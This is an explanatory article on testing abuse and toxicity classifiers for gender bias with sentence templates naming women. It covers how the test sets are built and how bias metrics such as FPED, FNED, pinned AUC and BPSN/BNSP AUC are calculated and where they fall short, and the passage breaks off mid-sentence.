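# Gender bias in hate speech detection: testing classifiers with sentence templates that name women

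## What is being measured, and why do ordinary test sets miss it?

A program trained on sexist tweets labelled the harmless sentence "You are a good woman" sexist. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, suspected that the word "woman" caused the error.

An abuse classifier is a program that labels a text as abusive or not. Websites use these classifiers to remove comments or to decide which ones a human moderator should read first. Some detect hate speech (attacks on people because of the group they belong to), some detect toxicity, which also includes ordinary rudeness, and some detect only misogyny. To find out whether a classifier treats women differently, researchers usually test it on made-up sentences. They write a template such as "I hate [identity term]", where an identity term is a word that names a group of people or its members. They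 then fill the gap with words such as "women", "men" and "Muslims", and compare the classifier's mistakes. Female identity terms are those that refer to women or girls, including "she" and "wife" as well as "woman".

### Two errors and a threshold

An abuse classifier can flag a harmless text (a false positive) or miss an abusive one (a false negative). *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, calls the results over-moderation and under-moderation. When the texts are about women, over-moderation restricts harmless discussion of them, while under-moderation leaves hatred of them online.

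Most classifiers give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold above which a text is flagged. Suppose "You are a good woman" scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 it is a false positive, and with a threshold of 0.7 it passes. The higher threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, because any abusive comment that scores between 0.5 and 0.7 now passes too.

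The table below gives invented counts for a classifier that has judged 1,000 comments at one fixed threshold.

| | Harmless comments | False positives | False positive rate | Abusive comments | False negatives | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 900 | 45 | 5% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Comments with "woman" | 20 | 10 | 50% | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| All other comments | 880 | 35 | 4% | 70 | 17 | 24% |

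The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of abusive texts it misses. This classifier flags half of the harmless comments that contain "woman", but it looks decent if you see only the top row. There are only twenty such comments, so they have little effect on the overall FPR, which would have been 4% instead of 5% if the classifier had flagged them at the same rate as the others.

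The same classifier misses less abuse when the word "woman" is present, as we would expect if the word raises scores for harmless and abusive sentences alike. Combining the false positive and false negative rates into one figure would obscure this, so it helps to keep them separate.

Because both rates depend on the threshold, researchers also use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. It is the chance that a random abusive text scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The classifiers that Park and colleagues trained on the sexist tweets had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.91 on a held-out test set (labelled tweets from the same source that were not used in training), so they worked by the usual standard.

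### Bias in the model and unfairness in its use

Most of this work builds on the definition of bias in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). The paper defines a model as having unintended bias if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. Dixon, Li and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, a part of Google's parent company, on a toxicity classifier for the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They call this bias "unintended" because every toxicity classifier is intentionally biased to score toxic comments higher than harmless ones.

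Dixon and colleagues arrived at this definition by narrowing a broader one. They began with models that perform better for some demographic groups than for others, then narrowed the focus to comments about those groups, and finally to comments that contain particular words. They chose words because a website often has no information about who wrote a comment or who will read it, but it always has the text. As a result, the definition does not cover a comment about women that contains none of the chosen terms.

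A classifier has unintended bias if it flags too many harmless sentences about women or if it misses hatred of women. Fixing one of these problems could easily make the other worse.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish a model's bias from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. Suppose a model gives a high score to any comment containing "gay". Its bias is the same however the site uses it, but the effects on people differ. If the site deletes comments that score above a threshold, people who want to write about being gay are disadvantaged. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner while everyone else waits. If the site publishes reviewed comments in batches, perhaps nobody is worse off.

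### How a word becomes a cue

Dixon and colleagues traced the problem with "I am a gay man" to the training data, 127,820 comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Homosexual" (0.8% against 0.2%) and "queer" (0.3% against 0.06%) were also overrepresented in toxic comments, while "white" was nearly even, at 0.9% against 0.7%.

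In the held-out test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share holds for the data as a whole, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, six times the overall rate. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on these comments, and an easy way to do that is to raise the score whenever "gay" appears. The model was a neural network that could take context into account, so in principle it could have learned to tell an insult from a man describing himself. But the data had too few harmless comments containing the word for training to correct a model that ignored the difference.

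The held-out test set missed this because it came from the same comments and had the same imbalance. On the proportions above, roughly 160 of its 31,866 comments contained "gay", about 92 of them toxic and 68 harmless. A classifier that flagged all 160 based on that word alone would be right more often than wrong. Because the test set had nearly 29,000 harmless comments, the 68 mistakes would add less than a quarter of a percentage point to the FPR.

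Dixon and colleagues' results support this. When they retrained the model with extra harmless text containing the affected terms, its average AUC on the held-out set barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. On sentences made from templates, however, the differences in false positive rate between identity terms shrank by 29%. A developer who looked only at the held-out set would have seen no reason to prefer the retrained model.

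The same reasoning applies to words for women, but the direct evidence is limited. The frequencies that Dixon and colleagues published do not include "woman". The one word among them that refers only to women, "lesbian", was over-represented, appearing in 0.10% of toxic comments but 0.04% of all comments. "Gay" and "homosexual" were over-represented too, so the cause may be sexual orientation rather than gender. "Feminist" was not over-represented, appearing in 0.05% of both toxic comments and all comments. Park and colleagues inferred from their classifiers' behavior that female terms were over-represented in the sexist tweets, but they did not publish a count.

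The inference is plausible, though, because of how people collect such tweets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample would contain very few abusive examples to learn from. Dataset builders therefore look for abuse deliberately, often by searching for words that tend to accompany it. Wiegand and colleagues examined a collection of about 16,000 tweets closely related to the one Park and colleagues used. A great many of those tweets were about whether women should commentate on football, and the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer".

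The researchers then trained a classifier on the collection and gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but when they read the tweets themselves, they found that at most 5% were. If a classifier can learn to treat "football" as a sign of abuse this way, it can probably learn to treat "woman" as one too.

The ordinary test again missed the problem. Wiegand and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of abuse that the classifier finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The classifier scored 80.5 on held-out parts of the same collection, but between 53 and 62 on five collections that other researchers had gathered. Part of that drop may come from differences in what each collection counts as abuse, but Wiegand and colleagues merged the finer labels to limit this, and removing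 just 25 topic words lowered the score on the original collection to 74.7.

Newer data can also be unbalanced. In HateXplain, a widely used set of posts that people have labelled for hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled hate speech. The commercial services they audited in 2024 still relied on identity terms, although the effect was much smaller for female terms than for "gay".

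An ordinary test set can also show a gap between groups that comes largely from the choice of test sentences rather than from the model. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the large language model GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark included for only some groups.

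Templates deal with both problems by putting every identity term into the same sentences, both harmless and abusive. The term then gives no information about whether a sentence is abusive, so a classifier that relies on it will make visible mistakes.

Many studies of hate speech detection don't fully report an analysis of fairness or bias. Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025 and found that only 35.7% did, according to Vergani's (2026) summary of the review in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

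### Whose gender?

"Gender bias" in an abuse classifier can refer to the gender that the text names, the gender of the person it attacks, or the gender of the person who wrote it. These often coincide, but not always. "My wife says you are an idiot", sent to a man, names a woman and attacks a man. "Get back in the kitchen", sent to a woman, attacks her without using a female identity term. The text may not reveal the author's gender.

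Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, similarly distinguished between the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the speaker in conversation. The person spoken to is not always the victim, since people also insult women who are absent. The researchers built a program that guesses the gender of each and ran it on dialogue messages already labelled safe or offensive. Among messages to which it assigned a male or female gender, the program judged 29% of the offensive ones to be about women, compared with 19% of the safe ones, but judged 35% of the offensive ones to be from women, compared with 58% of the safe ones.

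These figures are rough, since on a set of sentences with known answers the program correctly guessed the gender of the person spoken about 63% of the time and the speaker's gender 72% of the time. Still, they suggest that a classifier trained on such messages might learn to associate mentions of women with hate speech and a feminine writing style with harmless speech. It would then flag sentences about women too often and sentences by women too rarely, so a study of the first kind of sentence and a study of the second could report "gender bias" in opposite directions.

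Measuring bias by author requires data that includes each author's gender. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, collected tweets with hate speech labels, 83,077 of them in English, and used a face analysis service to infer each author's gender from their profile photo. They avoided inferring gender from the tweets, because any difference in the classifier's errors between groups might then have come from the words used to assign gender. In a small check, the inferred gender agreed with human judgements for 94% of the English-speaking users.

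Huang and colleagues trained four classifiers on the English tweets. In three of them, the FPR for women's tweets differed from the FPR for men's by about 5.5 percentage points, though the published measure does not show which gender had the higher rate. In the fourth, the difference was only 0.9 points. But that classifier had an AUC of 0.58, which is close to guessing, and such a classifier can easily have similar error rates for both genders.

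Template tests vary the gender named in the text. In some abusive sentences, such as "I hate all [identity term]", this is also the gender of the people attacked. The tests do not cover the author's gender. Even Dixon and colleagues' template "I am a [identity term]" does not test it, because the researchers wrote the sentence themselves and it does not reflect how women write. Another of their templates begins "I am a [identity term] person and I hate your guts". Filled with "female", it names a woman as the abuser, so a classifier that lets it through has missed abuse, though not hatred of women.

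## How is a template test set built?

To build a template test set, researchers choose identity terms, write sentence frames, choose abusive and harmless words to fill a second slot in the frames, label the sentences, balance the abusive ones against the harmless ones, and check that the sentences are grammatical and make sense.

A very small test set could use two frames, "You are a [adjective] [identity term]" and "Being a [identity term] is [adjective]", both close to frames that Park and colleagues used. The identity terms could be two pairs, "woman" and "man", and "wife" and "husband". The adjectives could be "great", which is harmless, and "disgusting", which is abusive. Filling each frame with every combination of term and adjective gives 16 sentences.

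| Sentence with a female term | Sentence with a male term | Label of both |
|---|---|---|
| You are a great woman. | You are a great man. | Harmless |
| You are a great wife. | You are a great husband. | Harmless |
| You are a disgusting woman. | You are a disgusting man. | Abusive |
| You are a disgusting wife. | You are a disgusting husband. | Abusive |
| Being a woman is great. | Being a man is great. | Harmless |
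| Being a wife is great. | Being a husband is great. | Harmless |
| Being a woman is disgusting. | Being a man is disgusting. | Abusive |
| Being a wife is disgusting. | Being a husband is disgusting. | Abusive |

Every sentence with "disgusting" counts as abusive and every sentence with "great" counts as harmless, so nobody has to label them one by one. Each identity term appears in two abusive and two harmless sentences. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the identity term, so if a classifier flags "You are a great wife" and passes "You are a great husband", the change from "husband" to "wife" caused the different result.

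Each new word is combined with every word in the other slots, so a third adjective would add eight sentences, as would a third pair of terms. This is how researchers generate thousands of sentences from a page of words.

### Choosing the identity terms

Dixon and colleagues picked their 51 terms by hand. The 50 terms in their charts of error rates cover sexual orientation, religion, ethnicity, age and disability as well as gender, and only "female", "latina" and "lesbian" refer specifically to women. The choice of frames restricts the choice of terms. Nearly all of the 50 work as adjectives, because a frame such as "I am a [identity term] person, ask me anything" needs one. "Wife" and "she" do not fit that frame, although people use them far more often than "female person".

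Park and colleagues studied only gender, so they used pairs such as "man" and "woman". *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), which followed their procedure, also lists "actor" and "actress", "boy" and "girl", and "airman" and "airwoman".

Paired terms were used earlier to test sentiment systems, which estimate the emotion in a text. For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018), Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote 8,640 sentences, called the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and compared the scores that 219 systems gave to pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". The sentences had no correct scores, so the test could show that a system scored the two genders differently but not which score was wrong. Researchers have since run toxicity classifiers on the same sentences, according to the survey *Datasets for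 Fairness in Language Models* (2025).

A pair is only useful if its two words differ in gender and little else. "Daughter" and "son" come close. "Gal" and "guy", a pair in a later test set, are a poor match because "guy" is much more common, so a classifier will have seen it in many more contexts. Words with no counterpart, such as "feminist", are left out.

In *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) tested which words for women a misogyny classifier wrongly treated as signs of misogyny. The classifier was trained on 4,000 English tweets. They looked up synonyms of "woman" in an online thesaurus, added the plurals, and removed every term that appeared fewer than three times in those tweets, such as "gentlewoman".

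Researchers can use a thesaurus to find words they might not think of themselves. But it groups words that differ in tone and in who uses them, so a classifier may be right to treat two synonyms differently in the same template.

Nozza and colleagues removed the rare terms because they wanted to study words that appeared in the classifier's training tweets. The classifier used a model already trained on other text to turn each sentence into numbers, so mistakes on a word missing from the tweets might come from that model rather than from the tweets. This is a good reason, but removing the terms ties the list to one collection of tweets, and anyone who trained a classifier on a different collection would have to draw up a new list. The test also doesn't cover hatred expressed with unusual words for women.

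Three appearances is also a low minimum. About 45% of the tweets were misogynous, so if a word appeared in three tweets at random, all three would be misogynous about 9% of the time, and the classifier could wrongly learn to treat the word as a sign of misogyny. A difference between a common word and a rare one may therefore be due more to the amount of data than to how people talk about women.

Making a term plural often changes the target of a sentence. "You are a stupid woman" insults one person, whereas "I hate women" attacks a group, and under many definitions only the second is hate speech. If a term list contains both "woman" and "women", some of the measured difference between terms may come from whether a term is singular or plural.

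### Frames and filler words

Some frames need no second slot because their fixed words already make them harmless or abusive. Dixon and colleagues published examples such as "[identity term] people are just like everyone else" and "I hate all [identity term]". Nozza and colleagues instead used contrasting words in otherwise identical frames, pairing "[identity term] should be protected" with "[identity term] should be killed". They also contrasted "appreciate" with "hit" and "amazing" with "filthy".

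*Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany, 2023) lists all the words and sentence templates of a test set modelled on the one by Park and colleagues. The set has 3,006 sentences, a third with female terms, a third with male terms and a third with gender-neutral terms. Each third uses 13 nouns plus pronouns. The filler words are 32 adjectives and 8 verbs, half of them abusive. The counts below follow from these lists.

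| Frame | Sentences for each gender |
|---|---|
| You are a [adjective] [noun] | 13 × 32 = 416 |
| Being a [noun] is [adjective] | 13 × 32 = 416 |
| [verb] [noun] | 13 × 8 = 104 |
| She/he/they is/are [adjective] | 32 |
| I am a [noun] | 13 |
| I hate [plural noun] | 13 |
| I [verb] her/him/them | 8 |
| Total | 1,002 |

Two of the seven frames supply 83% of the sentences, because frames with an adjective slot generate many more sentences than frames without one. An error rate averaged over the whole set therefore mostly measures how the classifier handles "You are a..." and "Being a...", and its behavior on "I am a woman" has little effect. A researcher could avoid this by reporting each frame separately or giving each the same weight.

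The harmless words in this set are also very positive, such as "wonderful", "lovely" and "caring". Park and colleagues similarly used "great", "love" and "respect". If a classifier has learned to treat "woman" as a sign of abuse and "wonderful" as a sign of the opposite, it may pass "You are a wonderful woman" because the two cues cancel out, but still flag "I am a woman", which has no positive word. A set full of compliments therefore probably understates how often such a classifier would flag plain statements about women.

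*Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025), a paper on bias in language models, still uses frames like these. One is "You are a [adjective] [identity] [man/woman/person]", with room for a second identity before the noun. Combining an identity with "man" or "woman" lets a researcher check whether a model treats women of one group differently from men of the same group, which a list of single terms cannot do.

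### Labels without annotators

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues describe the sentences in the Dixon set as simple ones that should be clearly toxic or clearly non-toxic whichever identity term they contain. The method depends on this because, if swapping the term changes the right answer, a classifier that changes its answer is not making a mistake.

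The assumption is reasonable for rude adjectives and general toxicity. "You are a disgusting wife" and "You are a disgusting husband" are equally rude. It is less reasonable for "Being a wife is disgusting", which might come from someone who hates wives or from a wife who hates being married. The sentence is labeled "abusive" either way, because the label is based on the word "disgusting" rather than the meaning of the whole sentence.

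Labels that mark a template as harmless can also be doubtful. Nozza and colleagues label "[identity term] should be protected" as not misogynous, but some readers would find "women should be protected" paternalistic. A classifier trained on tweets labelled by such readers might reasonably flag it.

The label also depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect. Park and colleagues used the same test sentences for classifiers trained on sexist tweets and those trained on abusive tweets of all kinds. "You are a disgusting man" is abusive but not obviously sexist. A classifier trained to find sexism might not flag it, and the test would record a false negative on a male term. Some of the difference in results between male and female terms could therefore reflect a mismatch between the labels and the task. Sobhani and Delany (2024) point out in *Towards Fairer NLP Models* that researchers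 have to design templates separately for each task, and this mismatch is one reason why.

Because the filler word alone decides the label, a program that only looked for "disgusting" would get a perfect score on the miniature set above. It would correctly show no gender bias, but it would be useless as an abuse classifier. Real comments often contain abusive words without being abusive. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* includes 173 statements that quote hate speech to challenge it, and the language model MiniMax got 27 of them wrong. A set that takes its labels from filler words cannot include such sentences, although HateCheck, a later hand-written test suite, does.

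### Balance and grammar

Every term should appear in the same templates with the same fillers. When *Same Sentence, Different Construct* compared groups within the same templates, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero, but the differences in false negatives largely remained.

Each term should also have the same proportion of abusive sentences, because that proportion can change a term's bias score even when the classifier stays the same. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed this with the Dixon team's own test set in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*. They took the 1,514 sentences containing "gay" and deleted a random half of the harmless ones, leaving 1,136 sentences, two thirds of them toxic. They then tested an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, on both versions of the set. The bias score for "gay", on which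 higher is better, rose from 0.87 to 0.91.

This distortion affects scores calculated from both abusive and harmless sentences. It would not systematically change the false positive rate, which uses only the harmless ones, because a random half of them should contain about the same share of mistakes as the full set.

The last step is to read the generated sentences for errors. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did this for the Equity Evaluation Corpus, changing "she" to "her" where the grammar required it and "a" to "an" before a vowel. Abuse test sets can easily contain such errors. For example, Park and colleagues list "hi" and "congrats" among the words for a verb slot, and their frame "I am [identity term]", filled literally, gives "I am woman".

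Bad grammar may not matter much in a paired test. "I am woman" and "I am man" are equally odd, so the oddness should mostly cancel when the researcher compares them. But it does not cancel when a singular term is compared with a plural one. "Women should be protected" is ordinary English but "woman should be protected" is not, and a classifier may score them differently for reasons unrelated to misogyny. Bad grammar also occurs in Italian templates. *AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020) gives a test sentence whose subject, "femmina" (female), lacks its article.

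### What each design can answer

The three test sets differ in size, but the more important difference is in what they compare.

| | Dixon and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Nozza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers tested | Toxicity | Sexism; abuse in general | Misogyny |
| Identity terms | 51 hand-picked terms of many kinds | Male and female pairs | Words for women only |
| Sentences | About 77,000 | 1,152, in 576 pairs | 1,464 |
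| Abusive and harmless | Half and half | Balanced | Half and half |
| Sentences per term or gender | About 1,500 per term | 576 per gender | 122 per term, for 12 terms |
| Can show | Whether "female" causes more errors than "gay", "muslim" or "male" | Whether female terms cause more errors than male ones | Whether some words for women cause more errors than others |
| Cannot show | How "wife" or "she" affects the classifier | How women compare with groups other than men | How women compare with men |

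The Dixon set is by far the largest, but most of its sentences are about other groups. It has little more than "female" against "male" and "latina" against "latino" for comparing women and men. The much smaller Park set is better for measuring that gap because all of its sentences are relevant to it.

"Gender bias" can mean either a gap between genders or unevenness among words for women, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier flags 40% of harmless sentences containing "woman" and 40% of those containing "wife", but only 10% of those containing "man" or "husband". A paired test would show a gap of 30 percentage points between genders. A test with only female terms would show no unevenness, because "woman" and "wife" have the same error rate. It would show that the error rate is 40%, but not whether the female terms caused it, because it includes no sentences about men, which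 the classifier might flag just as often.

Suppose another classifier flags 10% of harmless sentences containing "woman" or "man", and 40% of those containing "wife" or "husband". The average is 25% for each gender, so the paired comparison shows no gender difference. The test with female terms alone shows a 30-point difference between "woman" and "wife". This is a real fault that will affect women who write about being wives, but it comes from words about marriage, and the test can't show that without including "husband".

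In the abusive half of the misogyny test, replacing female terms with male ones changes the correct label. "Women should be killed" is misogynous, but "men should be killed" is not, although it is also vile. The harmless half does not have this problem, because neither "appreciate women" nor "appreciate men" is misogynous. A researcher could therefore add male terms there and compare false positives between the genders, while keeping the abusive sentences for women only.

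## How is the gap between female and other terms calculated?

The simplest way is to subtract one error rate from another. If a classifier flags 30% of harmless sentences with female terms and 10% of those with male terms, the gap is 20 percentage points. But a test with 51 terms has 1,275 pairs of terms to compare, so researchers usually summarise the gaps in a single number.

Dixon and colleagues did this by comparing each term with the whole test set. They defined a false positive equality difference (FPED) and a false negative equality difference (FNED):

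FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on all the harmless sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate on those that contain the term t. The vertical bars turn a negative difference into a positive one, and Σₜ adds up the differences for all the terms. Both totals are zero if every term has the same error rates.

Park and colleagues used the same formulas with only two groups, male and female. The invented results below show how this works.

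| | Harmless sentences | False positives | FPR | Abusive sentences | False negatives | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female terms | 100 | 30 | 30% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Male terms | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 40 | 20% | 200 | 32 | 16% |

The FPED is |0.20 − 0.30| + |0.20 − 0.10| = 0.20, and the FNED is |0.16 − 0.12| + |0.16 − 0.20| = 0.08.

An FPED of 0.20 is the 20-point gap between the two genders' false positive rates. With two groups, the FPED always equals the gap, even if one group has more sentences, because the overall rate lies between the two groups' rates and its distances from them add up to the gap.

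With three or more groups, the FPED can be large even when the rates for women and men are close. Suppose the FPR is 30% for female terms, 28% for male terms and 2% for gender-neutral terms, with equally many sentences for each. The overall rate is 20%, and the FPED, which adds up each group's distance from that rate, is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.36, although women and men differ by only two points. The problem is larger in the Dixon set, where the FPED could be high because of "gay" and "queer" even if the classifier treated "female" exactly like "male". Comparing how a classifier treats women and men therefore requires the rates for the individual terms.

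The formulas also discard the direction of the gap. If the classifier had flagged 30 harmless sentences about men and 10 about women, the FPED would still be 0.20, so Park and colleagues had to state separately that the bias was towards female terms. In the table, the classifier flags harmless sentences about women more often than those about men, but it misses abuse of women less often. Someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that women were worse off by both measures.

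An equality difference needs to be read alongside a measure of accuracy, because a poor classifier can also have a low total. A classifier that flags every sentence has an FPED and an FNED of zero. Of the nine classifiers that Park and colleagues trained on sexist tweets, the one with the lowest FPED (0.136) also had the lowest AUC on the template sentences (0.536), which is little better than guessing.

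Chance also raises the total, because the distances cannot be negative. *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, a 2022 paper on measures of this general kind, warns that they can be statistically biased and so suggest a large disparity where none exists.

### Published totals that are too large

A false positive rate lies between 0 and 1, so no term's rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 1, and the FPED cannot exceed the number of terms. If each term has the same number of sentences, the limit is about half the number of terms. The overall rate is then the average of the terms' rates, and the FPED is largest when half of the terms have a rate of 0 and the other half have a rate of 1, which puts each term 0.5 away from the average.

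Dixon and colleagues reported an FPED of 74.13 for 51 terms, and Nozza and colleagues reported 17.49 for 12. Neither value is possible under the formula, because each term adds at most 1 to the total.

The most likely explanation is that both totals are sums over several training runs. Training a neural network involves some randomness, so both teams trained their original model ten times. Dividing the published totals by ten gives plausible values for a single run.

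| | Terms or groups | Highest possible FPED | Published FPED | FPED per run | Average distance per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, original model | 51 | about 25.5 | 74.13 | 7.41 | 0.145 |
| Nozza and colleagues, original model | 12 | 6 | 17.49 | 1.75 | 0.146 |
| Park and colleagues, highest value | 2 | 1 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.183 |

Park and colleagues also trained each model ten times, but they averaged the results, so their figures need no correction.

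The large totals are probably sums over repeated training runs rather than percentages. If they were percentages, 74.13 would mean 0.7413. Neither paper explains its scale, so this is an inference from the numbers. Conversation AI (2018), the project that published the code for the Dixon study, provides a notebook that groups repeated training runs into "model families" and calculates one equality difference for each family. Its example uses pinned AUC, a measure explained below, and squares the distances before adding them. The result for the original type of model is 0.036, which implies a typical distance of about 0.015 per term if the sum covers all three runs in the family, or 0.027 if it covers one. The published pinned AUC total for the original model, 6.37, fits these distances far better as a sum over ten runs, which gives 0.012 per term, than as a percentage, which gives 0.001.

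The scale does not affect comparisons within one paper, provided it is the same for every model. Dixon and colleagues achieved a 29% reduction by retraining, from 74.13 to 52.94, and the reduction would still be 29% if both figures were divided by ten.

Totals from different papers are not directly comparable. The Dixon model's total of 74.13 is about four times the Nozza model's 17.49, but the two are almost identical after correction for the number of runs and terms. Even the corrected totals are a poor basis for comparing the models' bias, because one study compared many kinds of identity and the other compared only words for women, and the studies used different sentences and thresholds.

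### How the threshold changes the result

A classifier's false positive rate depends on the score threshold for labelling a sentence hateful. Suppose a classifier gives four harmless sentences scores of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 when they contain "wife", and 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 when they contain "husband". Every sentence scores 0.2 higher with "wife", but the FPED ranges from 0 to 0.5 depending on the threshold.

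| Threshold | Flagged with "wife" | Flagged with "husband" | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Dixon and colleagues used the equal error rate threshold, the score at which a classifier's false positive rate equals its false negative rate. They found this threshold for each model on the ordinary held-out comments, then applied it to the templates. Park and colleagues also used equal error rate thresholds, but Nozza and colleagues used 0.5 for every model.

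Setting the threshold at the equal error rate is better for comparing models, because it adjusts to each model's scores. Two classifiers might rank every sentence in the same order, but if one gives lower scores throughout, a fixed threshold of 0.5 can produce different FPEDs for them. Adding harmless texts to the training data, as Nozza and colleagues did, is likely to lower scores overall. At a fixed threshold, false positive rates for all terms may then fall towards zero, leaving less room for them to differ. Some of the apparent reduction in bias would come from the classifier flagging fewer texts, and Nozza and colleagues did find that their retrained models missed more misogyny.

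The equal error rate also has a drawback, because websites don't have to use it. A site that deletes comments automatically may well prefer a much higher threshold to avoid deleting harmless ones, and the gap at that threshold could be larger or smaller than the published one.

### Pinned AUC and its faults

Dixon and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not depend on a threshold. The AUC meets that requirement, but they used a simulated classifier to show why calculating it separately for each term is not enough. The classifier scored comments containing "tall", "average" or "short", and it gave much higher scores to comments with "short", toxic or not. Among comments with the same word, it still ranked most toxic comments above harmless ones, so the AUC was 0.93 for each word. For all the comments together, the AUC was only 0.79, because harmless comments with "short" outscored many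 toxic comments with the other words. This lower AUC is evidence of a problem, but it can't be used on its own to identify the word responsible.

Their solution was pinned AUC. To calculate it for "short", they combined a sample of comments containing the word with an equally large sample from the whole test set, then calculated the AUC of the mixture. The result was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the other words, which correctly identifies "short" as the problem.

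A little over a year later, the same team, with Daniel Borkan as lead author, warned in a report on the measure's limitations that pinned AUC can hide different kinds of bias unless researchers carefully control the proportions of abusive and harmless texts. This is because an AUC compares pairs of texts, one abusive and one harmless. In the mixture, each text can come from either the sample for the term or the sample of the whole set, which makes four kinds of pair. Pinned AUC is therefore a weighted average of the AUCs for these four kinds, and the weights depend on how many abusive and harmless texts each sample contains.

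This explains the earlier result for "gay", where deleting half of the harmless sentences raised pinned AUC from 0.87 to 0.91 with no change to the classifier. The weights below are calculated from the proportions, assuming that half of the whole set is abusive.

| Abusive text from | Harmless text from | Weight before deletion | Weight after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gay" sentences | "Gay" sentences | 25% | 23% |
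| "Gay" sentences | Whole set | 25% | 34% |
| Whole set | "Gay" sentences | 25% | 17% |
| Whole set | Whole set | 25% | 26% |

A classifier that scores harmless sentences with "gay" too high will do worst on the third kind of pair in the table, which compares those sentences with abusive sentences about other groups. The score improved because the deletion cut the weight of these pairs by about a third.

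A balanced template set avoids this, but real comments are rarely balanced, because some groups receive more abuse than others. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) recommends ranking groups by pinned AUC, with the lowest value indicating the most bias, but that ranking is unreliable if the share of toxic comments differs between groups.

Even with balanced data, pinned AUC falls whether a term raises or lowers scores, so it cannot distinguish a classifier that flags harmless sentences about women from one that misses hatred of them. Nozza and colleagues left it out of their misogyny study, citing its published limitations and its sensitivity to how samples are drawn.

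### Separate measures for separate errors

In *Nuanced Metrics*, Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with five measures that each use only part of the data. They divide the test set into a "subgroup" of texts that mention a particular group and a "background" of all other texts.

The sketch below shows the scores of 16 invented texts. Each "h" is a harmless text and each "A" is an abusive one. The classifier scores texts containing "woman" 0.25 higher than comparable texts without it.

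```
                 Score
                 0.0     0.2     0.4     0.6     0.8     1.0
Without "woman"    h   h   h   h   A   A   A   A
With "woman"                 h   h   h   h   A   A   A   A
```

No single threshold separates the harmless texts from the abusive ones in both rows. A threshold of 0.42 does so in the top row but flags two of the four harmless texts with "woman". Raising it to 0.62 would clear those two but miss two abusive texts in the top row.

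Three of the measures are AUCs:

- **Subgroup AUC** uses only the bottom row. It is low if the classifier cannot tell abusive texts about women from harmless ones. Here it is 1, because the classifier ranks them perfectly.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless texts with "woman" to abusive texts without it. A low value points to false positives on texts about women. Here the abusive text has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the value is 0.81.
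- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares abusive texts with "woman" to harmless texts without it. A low value points to missed abuse of women. Here it is 1.

"Positive" in these names means abusive, as in "false positive". If "woman" lowered scores by the same amount, the results would reverse, with a low BNSP AUC and a BPSN AUC of 1. Each measure uses harmless texts from only one row and abusive texts from only one row. Deleting a random half of the harmless texts containing "woman" would therefore leave the values roughly unchanged, unlike with pinned AUC.

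The other two measures are the average equality gaps. They compare like with like: the negative gap compares harmless texts with and without the term, and the positive gap does the same for abusive texts. Ignoring ties, each gap is the chance that a random text with the term scores higher than a random text without it, minus one half:

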